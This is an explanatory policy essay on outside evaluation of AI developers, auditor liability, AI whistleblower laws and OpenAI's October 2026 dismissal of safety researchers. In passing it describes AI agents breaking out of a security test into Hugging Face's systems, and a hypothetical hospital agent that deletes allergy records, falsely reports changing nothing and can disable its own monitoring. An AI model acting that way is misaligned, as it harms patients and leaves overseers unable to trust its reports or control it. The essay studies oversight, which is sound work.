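However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers couldn't check it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Its right to redact anything non-public from this assessment was much broader than the one in the terms it had announced for the embedded team three weeks earlier. METR used its own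 right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and published a list of important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how it speeds up its research would be useful to competitors, but a skeptical reader may need the same details. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR employees who investigated OpenAI, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so evaluators rely heavily on judgment, and others need the evidence to challenge their conclusions.

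In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No," arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks that rules like those for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside.

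METR's record is better than this criticism suggests. In May it publicly concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claims about automated research (METR, 2026), and Anthropic still expanded METR's access in October. But Gyges is right about METR's limited authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but unlike a bank, which can't remove its examiners, Anthropic could end METR's access if it was willing to accept the bad publicity.

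### What a better contract could do

Charnock and colleagues propose terms that would make it harder for a developer to influence evaluators' findings. These terms would matter if, for example, evaluators found that a company's monitoring misses 20 percent of risky actions by its agents, although the company has told the public that its monitoring is comprehensive.

The company could first object that the missed actions lie outside the agreed review. Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators the same access as the company's own risk-assessment staff or senior alignment researchers, who study whether models behave as intended. They would also let evaluators request more access and require the company to give a specific reason for any refusal. At OpenAI, this could have entitled evaluators to the larger set of transcripts, which the company provided at its discretion. However, a company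 couldn't predict how much sensitive material it would have to disclose, and arguments over each request could delay the work.

The evaluators may also worry about how they found the problem, since a test on a live system might have set off alarms or exposed something they weren't supposed to see. A legal safe harbor in the contract would stop the company from suing them for good-faith work within the agreed scope, so they wouldn't need to leave out a finding to hide how they got it. But it is hard to define the scope precisely enough, and an evaluator who follows an unexpected lead could lose protection when they need it most. The safe harbor therefore needs a quick way to extend the scope.

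The company faces legal risk too, because a court could order it or the evaluators to hand over the findings. Charnock and colleagues mention that a US federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The contract can require evaluators to warn the company about such a demand and ask the court for confidentiality, but it can't override a court order. A developer that volunteers for an assessment may therefore create evidence against itself, a risk that a competitor avoids by refusing one.

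The company may want to remove the 20 percent figure from the evaluators' draft. Under the proposed limits on redaction, it could remove sensitive information but not a finding that merely makes it look bad. It could argue that the figure is sensitive because attackers could learn from it how weak the monitoring is. The evaluators might then have to replace the number with a general description, but they could state that the redaction affected their conclusions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), for example, discusses Anthropic's redactions as well as its argument. Readers would still lose the detail, and negotiations over each passage could delay publication.

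Whoever has editorial control can decide whether the report says that the monitoring "missed one in five risky actions" or that it "could benefit from broader coverage". Charnock and colleagues would let the developer correct factual errors and publish a reply, but leave the wording to the evaluators. They also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings and disclose only that a review took place. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it seems a bad trade for anything beyond a first pilot, because evaluators who know that the company can block their report have a strong reason to make it less alarming. Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers should guarantee not to block publication.

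Finally, the company might accept the report and do nothing. The proposal would make a senior employee responsible for responding, and would send serious unresolved problems to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In a later stage, evaluators could go to a government agency. With somebody else to turn to, they would be less tempted to tone down a warning to keep the company cooperative. But a board may be reluctant to delay a profitable model, and the prospect of a report to the government could discourage developers from hosting evaluators at all.

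Charnock and colleagues also suggest rules against conflicts of interest. These could require evaluators to wait before taking a job at a developer they had assessed, as some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Evaluation organizations could also rotate their staff. Both measures would be difficult in a field with so few qualified people, and each new evaluator would need time to learn the company's systems.

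These terms work only while there is a contract. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to sign another contract, and if assessments are occasional, it can ask for them when it expects good results. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a continuous presence, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. That would stop the company from choosing when it is assessed, but it would also give evaluators more time to befriend the people they assess.

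### What the laws require

A law can prevent a developer from refusing an assessment. Several governments have started to write rules for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems or their developers.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock et al.). They also agree to give outside evaluators free access to study models already on the market, and not to retaliate against them legally or technically for testing or publishing. The evaluators must meet conditions, such as handling user data properly and following the company's disclosure procedure. A company can normally delay publication by no more than 30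 business days.

This combines a legal and a technical safe harbor, which none of the five developers' policies discussed above clearly did. But evaluators have to apply to the company for access, so the protection doesn't cover someone who only has an ordinary account. A developer can also decline to sign the code and show that it complies with the AI Act in some other way.

Kalkar and colleagues summarize the different approaches US states have taken. Illinois has the strongest requirement. From 2028, its SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. California's SB 813 lets organizations earn an official designation as an independent verification organization (IVO) by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but no company has to use one. Connecticut's HB 5222 set up a pilot in which the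 state can select up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against its own risk standards.

Two proposals in Congress would require assessments nationwide. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. According to a summary from Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire a licensed IVO and give it sufficient access to company materials. The IVO would send its audits to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and could refer violations to the US attorney general. A separate section would protect whistleblowers. For three years, the draft would also override state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, which could include the Illinois audit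 requirement.

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would require an assessment by a licensed IVO every six months.

| Law or proposal | Status | Does a developer need an outside assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In use since 2025 | Yes, if it signs, with some exceptions |
| California SB 813 | Passed September 2026 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028 if it is a large frontier developer |
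| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | Pilot program with up to five IVOs |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, June 2026 | Yes, if its revenue exceeds $500 million |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026 | Yes, every six months if it is a large frontier developer |

A legal requirement gives evaluators a more secure position than an invitation does, but an annual audit could miss several generations of models. A company that faithfully followed a weak safety plan could also do well in an audit that checks only whether it followed the plan. The House draft addresses the second problem by requiring IVOs to also judge whether the plan is adequate.

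### Should auditors be immune from lawsuits?

The House draft would make IVOs immune from claims over losses caused by an AI model they had audited. It isn't clear whether the FRONTIER AI Act would do the same.

The best argument for immunity is the size of the possible claims. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. METR, one of the best-funded nonprofit evaluators, announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. A single successful lawsuit over a catastrophe could cost more than ten times that amount, and an insurer would have little history on which to base a price.

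The auditor's judgment would also be easy to criticize in hindsight. Under the draft, an IVO must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Careful people could disagree about that, and after a disaster a jury might find it hard to believe that an honest auditor had thought the risk acceptable.

The case against immunity is that it would remove one reason for auditors to be careful, while leaving them a reason to please the client. But without immunity, an auditor might be better off refusing the work. For example, a hypothetical firm makes a profit of $600,000 a year from auditing one developer. Even if it works carefully, it faces a 1 percent chance each year that a court will wrongly make it pay $100 million. Its expected loss is therefore $1 million a year, which is more than its profit. With immunity, the audit would be profitable.

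Suppose the firm finds a serious flaw. Reporting it plainly raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, which costs the firm an expected $300,000 in the next year alone. Softening the report avoids that cost, and the same immunity that brought honest firms into the market prevents victims of a later disaster from suing this firm for having softened its report.

Evidence from other professions only partly answers whether immunity would make auditors careless. Doctors didn't become noticeably careless when states limited malpractice suits. But patients want careful doctors, while AI developers may prefer lenient auditors, so the medical results could make immunity for auditors look safer than it is.

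Financial auditing is a closer comparison, and it suggests that lawsuits alone are not enough. Investors could sue Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, yet it approved Enron's misleading accounts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which relied mainly on closer supervision and stricter rules on independence. After the act, auditors exposed a much larger share of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. The comparison is rough, since Arthur Andersen's collapse may also have frightened other auditors into being more careful. It also doesn't show what auditors would do if nobody could sue them, because they remained liable throughout.

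License revocation takes the place of lawsuits in the House draft. The government could revoke an IVO's license for a serious failure of independence, outdated methods or breaking the rules. That is a strong threat to a firm that does no other work, but it depends on a regulator noticing a lenient audit, perhaps before anything has gone wrong. Victims could still sue the developer, so immunity for the IVO wouldn't necessarily leave them without compensation.

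A narrower immunity looks better than the one in the summary, which lists no exception for careless or dishonest audits. Congress could protect IVOs that followed published methods and reported what they found, but let victims sue an IVO that was reckless or concealed a problem. It could also cap damages at an amount insurers would cover. A careful firm would still have some legal costs, because it might have to prove it met the conditions, but it would no longer risk bankruptcy over an honest mistake.

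### Who pays the evaluator, and who chooses it

Immunity would not stop a developer from replacing an IVO that criticized it. Both the Illinois law and the House draft require the developer to retain an auditor, which normally means choosing one and paying it. If several organizations hold licenses, a developer can look for the most agreeable one.

METR avoids part of this problem by refusing payment from the companies for its independent assessments. It still accepts free use of their models, which it valued at about $400,000 for the Hugging Face investigation. An evaluator that depends on such credits would find it hard to do the same work after a dispute with the developer. Donations make METR less dependent on developers, but few organizations could raise $71 million, and donors may have interests of their own. Commercial firms such as Accenture generally need paying clients.

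Kalkar and colleagues would end direct payment of evaluators by the developers they evaluate. For example, developers could pay into a common fund, which a public body would use to hire a qualified IVO for each developer. The firm in the earlier example would lose nothing by reporting the flaw, because the developer could no longer fire it. Congress could build on the House draft, which would already let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation charge large developers fees.

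Letting a government choose the evaluator also has risks. Officials could favor evaluators who share their politics, and Kalkar and colleagues warn about both ideological and industry capture. Developers could also fairly complain if the government sent them an evaluator with poor security. Evaluators can be breached: METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models. The developer could have a limited right to object, giving reasons for the public body to review.

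For now there may be too few evaluators for any of this to work well. METR took part in every embedded assessment described here, and the same few organizations appear in most of the new agreements. A public body that wanted to assign evaluators at random would often have only two or three to choose from, and some of them would already be working for the developer.

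## Whistleblower laws for employees of AI companies

An AI company's employees already have the access that outside evaluators must negotiate for, and they may know about a problem months before an evaluator arrives. But employees who report a problem could lose their jobs, and many could also lose equity worth far more than a year's pay. In 2024 it became public that OpenAI had used this equity to discourage departing employees from criticizing it.

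### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a share of the company that vests, or becomes theirs, over several years. When people left, OpenAI asked them to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company. The promise lasted for life, and those who signed couldn't reveal that they had made it. Anyone who refused could lose equity that had already vested. These terms ruled out even criticism based entirely on public facts, whereas a confidentiality agreement protects particular information, such as the design of a model.

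Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign. This put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Kokotajlo said this was about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms in May 2024. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and the company released most former employees from the promise. Kokotajlo kept his stake. The p in the rule B > p × C + A may have been close to zero all along, but departing employees had no way to know that. Even a 5 percent chance of losing $2 million is an expected loss of $100,000, which is a lot to pay to be able to criticize a former employer.

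In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements broke the rule against impeding reports, which the SEC had enforced against KBR. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such reports.

Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published an open letter in June, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to support open criticism, and to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other ways of raising a concern have failed. Companies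 were likely to resist the last request because it would let an employee decide when the other ways had failed.

### Dangers that break no law

The letter also said that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried the signatories weren't illegal. An AI engineer who thinks her company's safeguards are too weak may have no law to cite, unlike an accountant who reports invented sales and can cite the securities laws.

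Sayidali and colleagues illustrate this with the agents that broke out of an OpenAI security test and into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. If an employee had seen the danger beforehand and warned a government agency, it is unclear whether any law would have protected the warning, because a break-in is illegal but running a risky test generally isn't. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only if they work for the government. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, with New York as the exception.

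Legislators can address this problem by protecting reports of danger directly, as New York does, or by imposing safety duties on developers, so that ignoring a danger becomes illegal. The European Union has mainly taken the second approach. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee who reports a developer for failing to do this is reporting a breach of the law.

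### Who can report what

The table below compares the laws and the main US proposals. The critical safety incidents in its first row include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control over a model.

| Law or proposal | Who has protection | Illegal conduct they can report | Lawful dangers they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Violations of SB 53 | Catastrophic ones: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
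| New York's RAISE Act and labor law | Employees and individual contractors, under the labor law | Violations of any law | A "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, their staff, and others who learn of a breach through their work | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act | None, unless the AI Act requires the developer to deal with them |
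| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees | Violations of federal law involving AI | A "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security |
| Defense bill amendment | Employees and contractors | As in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act | As in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
| Section 113 of the Great American AI Act draft | Employees and individual contractors | Violations of federal law related to AI | None in its main definition, but perhaps some through a cross-reference |

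SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also requires developers to report safety incidents to California. New York's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower section, so employees there rely on the state's general labor law, which is broader than California's AI-specific whistleblower law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense policy bill. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment adds contractors to the people protected.

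The US rules give outside evaluators little protection. Section 113 defines an employer as someone who pays the covered person for work. If METR assesses a developer without payment, METR's staff could use the section against METR but probably not against a developer that cut off their access. The section would protect a self-employed evaluator whom the developer pays directly. The EU directive is broader and also covers people who work for a contractor or supplier. Someone who tests a chatbot at home with an ordinary account would probably fall outside all of these rules.

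| Law or proposal | Whom they can tell | Main remedies | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act | Court orders, including temporary ones, and legal fees | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | A supervisor or public body, usually after trying to alert the employer | Reinstatement, lost pay and sometimes punitive damages | Labor law in force; RAISE Act takes effect January 2027 |
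| EU | The employer, a national authority or the EU's AI Office; the public in limited cases | Set by each country, including compensation | Applies to AI Act breaches since August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or managers | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Not enacted |
| Defense bill amendment | As in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act | As in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not confirmed in the final bill |
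| Section 113 | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or managers | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Discussion draft |

The AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. People can write in any official EU language, send documents and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. At first the channel offered confidentiality, but people who used it had only partial protection against retaliation because the EU Whistleblower Directive did not yet cover the whole AI Act.

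The directive helps employees most by shifting the burden of proof. If a company fires or demotes someone who made a protected report, the court presumes that the report was the reason, and the company has to prove otherwise. Under SB 53 and section 113, which follow the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the employee must first show that the report contributed to the company's decision.

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case. Rules that make retaliation easier to prove would help only if a law protected her objections, and it might not, because a plan to release a risky product may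 be legal.

SB 53 offers a fast remedy, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act mostly lacked in practice. An employee can ask a court for temporary relief while the case continues, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on other employees. A fired safety researcher might get her job back in weeks, while her work and contacts are still current.

### One report under two thresholds

Suppose 40 hospitals use an AI agent to update patients' charts. An engineer at the company that makes it finds that the agent sometimes deletes a drug allergy from a record and then reports that it changed nothing. She estimates from test results that about three patients a month will have a serious reaction. Her managers decide to wait to fix the flaw until the next version, due in six months. She doesn't know of any law this breaks, but she reports the flaw to a federal health regulator.

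SB 53 would probably not protect the engineer. At three patients a month, the total would pass 50 in the 17th month, but the law counts only deaths and injuries from a single incident. The harm must also come from the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A deleted allergy doesn't obviously fit any of these. And if she works on the hospital product and has no responsibility for critical safety incidents, SB 53 doesn't cover her at all.

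Under Grassley's bill, the engineer would ask whether the danger is substantial and specific. Courts have interpreted these words in cases about federal employees. When Teresa Chambers challenged her firing as chief of the US Park Police, an appeals court considered how likely, imminent and serious the harm was. The engineer has good answers on all three points. She would also need to show that the company hadn't responded appropriately, and a six-month delay could well count. Even if her estimate was wrong, the bill would protect her as long as her belief was reasonable.

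Now suppose the engineer works on the company's safety team and finds that the agent can turn off its own monitoring and change drug orders at all 40 hospitals at once. One failure could injure hundreds of people, and the agent would be escaping its developer's control, so she could reasonably rely on either law. If she only felt that the next model would be too dangerous to release, and couldn't explain how it would hurt anyone, neither law would be likely to help, because her warning wouldn't be specific.

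Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal threshold because AI risks are uncertain, and note that courts have not required a looming catastrophe. Koch, a co-author, founded an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, but the argument is good. An employee can often see that a safeguard is failing without being able to estimate how many people a single accident would kill. A company could fairly reply that the lower threshold will bring many ordinary disputes about product quality under whistleblower law. The hospital case is close to such a dispute, and the company may have thought that a rushed fix would cause worse errors.

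### Section 113 of the House draft

The draft Great American AI Act borrows from several bipartisan bills, including for its whistleblower protections, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out. Section 113 is structured much like Grassley's bill, but it defines an "AI violation" as a violation of federal law related to AI and doesn't mention danger. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the section as protecting people who report violations of federal AI laws.

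But Section 113 also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the law for federal employees, one of which includes reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The hospital engineer's lawyer could argue that Congress meant to give private employees the same protection. The company's lawyer could answer that those paragraphs concern reports by government employees, and that Congress would have included warnings about dangerous AI in the definition if it had wanted to protect them. Congress could avoid possible years of litigation by adding a sentence to the bill that settles the question.

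The illegality test may also matter less than it appears, because other parts of the draft would create new duties. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the federal government by the same deadlines as in California. These incidents would include any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures. If a company hid such a failure, an employee could report the concealment as a violation. But the reporting duty would apply only to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue. Section 113 has no such limit, so employees of smaller companies would also have the right to report violations, but fewer federal rules would apply to their employers.

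As under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to a federal court if the department took more than 180 days. No employment contract could force the case into private arbitration. The draft allows up to six years for bringing the court case, but it sets no deadline for the first complaint and instead refers to the procedure for airline employees, which allows 90 days. If that deadline applies, someone who waited four months to complain could lose the right to go to court as well. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act began with the same deadline, and many employees missed it before Congress extended it. The drafters could avoid this problem by writing a longer deadline into section 113.

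### What happened to the defense bill amendment

Congress passes a defense policy bill every year, so legislators often try to attach other proposals to it. That made the Grassley–Coons amendment the most promising way to protect AI whistleblowers in 2026. But filing an amendment doesn't make it part of the bill. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill that the full House had passed with one that had come only from the Senate Armed Services Committee.

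The House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the FY2027 National Defense Authorization Act on December 8 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). No one has confirmed that it includes the whistleblower protections, so an employee would be unwise to rely on them. If Congress leaves them out, the separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act will lapse when the session ends in early January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

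### Whether federal law would remove state protections

Section 121 of the Great American AI Act draft would preempt any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, meaning that states could not enforce it. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the section to most affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, an audit law that also protects whistleblowers.

The draft makes exceptions for laws of general applicability and for laws about what happens once a model is in use. New York's labor law, which applies to every industry, should therefore remain in force, as should California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report illegal conduct. SB 53's whistleblower provisions are harder to classify. California could argue that they regulate how employers treat staff, not how companies develop models. A developer would reply that they apply only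 to companies that train frontier models and are part of a law about training them.

A court might also treat reports about AI systems in use differently from reports about systems in development. A state could probably still protect an employee who warns about the hospital agent, which is already in use. State protection would be at greater risk for an employee who warns about a model still in training. That would be unfortunate, because a warning before release can prevent the most harm.

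In exchange, employees in California would get section 113, which provides double back pay and protects contractors. They could lose SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic danger. They could also lose the requirements that frontier developers tell employees about their rights and give them a reasonable way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The Future of Privacy Forum finds both requirements in the California and Illinois laws but not in the federal draft. The preemption would end after three years unless Congress renewed it, while section 113 has no expiration date.

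None of this is imminent. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that industry, civil society and labor groups opposed the draft within two weeks of its release. In July the draft's sponsors introduced a separate bill on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith think the new Congress could produce a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). Congress has also been wary of overriding the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

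### Company policies and the first year of SB 53

Companies can protect employees without a law. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, five months after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy gives employees an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith, and confirms that employees can report to government agencies. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024 one of its founders said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns, and it later added a similar promise to its safety policy.

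A company's internal whistleblowing policy can cover dangers that no law mentions, and an employee who trusts it may get a problem fixed within days. But the company investigates itself and decides whether its own managers have retaliated. Publishing the policy helps a little, because outsiders and departing staff can then compare the company's conduct with its promises.

SB 53 has made part of this compulsory for the largest developers. They must provide an anonymous reporting channel, update the employee monthly on the investigation, and share reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter. Sharing them with the board would make it harder for a manager to suppress a warning.

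It is too early to say whether employees use the law. Reports to the attorney general are confidential, and the first annual summary, with anonymized totals, is due in 2027. No court appears to have interpreted the whistleblower provisions yet. The best-known accusation that a company broke SB 53 came from an outside watchdog group, the Midas Project. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required, and OpenAI denied it. The group worked from published documents, so the case doesn't show whether employees feel safer.

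### What the bills leave out

Sayidali and colleagues think the federal bills get most things right but miss some of the pressures that keep AI employees quiet. Kokotajlo's case shows one of them. He wanted to be free to warn the public, but none of the US laws and proposals in the tables protects someone who goes straight to a journalist. Section 113 would stop a company from using a contract to take away an employee's right to report to the government, but it would not clearly stop the company from offering $2 million of equity in exchange for silence toward everyone else. The EU directive protects public disclosure if authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

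The proposals also rely heavily on legal claims made after the harm has happened. They offer no reward and no income during the dispute, although rewards and income security have the strongest evidence of increasing reports in finance. Double back pay would make a successful claim worth more, but the employee would still have no salary while the claim was pending.

Employers object that a useful report about an AI model may contain trade secrets, such as how the company trained it, or describe a weakness that an attacker could exploit. Agencies can suffer data breaches, and once a competitor or a foreign government has the information, no court can take it back. The US bills address this mainly by protecting employees who report to a regulator, Congress or a responsible manager, but not those who post the details online. That seems a reasonable compromise if the agency has secure systems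 and staff who understand the report, but a whistleblower law doesn't provide either.

Trade-secret law has the same gap that the Right to Warn letter identified. Since 2016, a federal law has let people disclose trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The hospital engineer might therefore keep her job under Grassley's bill but still have to defend herself against a trade-secret claim, because the danger she reported was legal. Congress could extend the 2016 protection to confidential reports of a substantial and specific danger. This would add little risk for companies, since employees can already give the same officials the same secrets when they suspect a violation.

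## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety staff in a dispute partly about sharing information with private safety organizations. AI businesses have begun to invite such organizations into their companies, but US whistleblower laws mostly protect employees who take a concern to the government or to a manager.

Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's inquiry into its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR's outside investigation. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team. She had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In July, more than a thousand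 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter calling for such a slowdown.

### From the dismissals to Congress

The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on October 1. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak later said OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

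The three did not comment publicly for about a week. On October 7 an OpenAI research leader wrote in a memo to staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The next day the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They urged the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, and let its safety researchers talk openly with those outside the company. They also denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, a technology news site.

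OpenAI replied on October 9 that it agreed with these recommendations but had fired the three for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Two weeks later the *Wall Street Journal* published a longer investigation, which Hindustan Times also ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026). OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research.

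Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI on October 29, as *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why sharing it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted its chief executive to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

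The deadline for answers was November 13. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, and none of the three researchers appears to have sued. The lawmakers could not compel answers, but Democrats will control both chambers from January, and a congressional committee could then issue a subpoena.

### What each side says

OpenAI has not published its evidence, so the most specific descriptions of the charges come from the people it fired.

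| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job. OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organizations, which implied that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared the company's intellectual property. The joint letter adds that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. |
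| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. |

OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that they had mishandled information beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that contact with evaluators was at least part of the case against them. But Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it described a "pattern of misconduct" to *Fortune*. OpenAI's general explanation has otherwise changed little since October 1, which makes it less likely that the company invented a reason after the criticism began. Balesni still considers the explanation a pretext.

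OpenAI could still be right despite the researchers' answers. Wang explains why she still had access to the inbox, but doesn't say whether she opened it after her recruiting work ended. Balesni denies sharing intellectual property, but OpenAI's rules on "sensitive information" may cover much more than that. Korbak had to talk to METR, but he may not have been allowed to tell it everything.

It also isn't clear what information was involved. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a *Bloomberg* report that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes suspected leaks of model designs, which would be more serious. If the relevant messages have disappeared, it may be impossible for OpenAI to prove a leak or for the researchers to disprove one. The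 public can't compare the dismissals with how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same policies.

### Which disclosures the law protects

Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, commented before the three researchers had given their accounts. Nolan quotes his view that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He wrote that disclosure to an outside safety organization is "not protected by any law that I'm aware of" and probably shouldn't be. He reserved judgment on whether OpenAI was right to fire the researchers.

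If Korbak told METR about a weakness in OpenAI's monitoring that the company wanted to withhold, California's SB 53 would probably not protect him, however serious the weakness was, because METR is a private nonprofit. SB 53 would protect the same report to the state attorney general, Rob Bonta, if Korbak reasonably believed that the weakness created a catastrophic danger or violated the act. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI that same week in a broader inquiry into AI cybersecurity incidents.

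The researchers might have a better claim based on what they said inside OpenAI. According to Hindustan Times, they had been fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. SB 53 can protect warnings to managers with the power to act. But the researchers would have to show that they had warned of a specific catastrophic danger or a violation, not just disagreed about policy, and that their warnings contributed to the dismissals. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Repeated violations by the researchers would help its case, especially if it had dismissed other people for similar ones.

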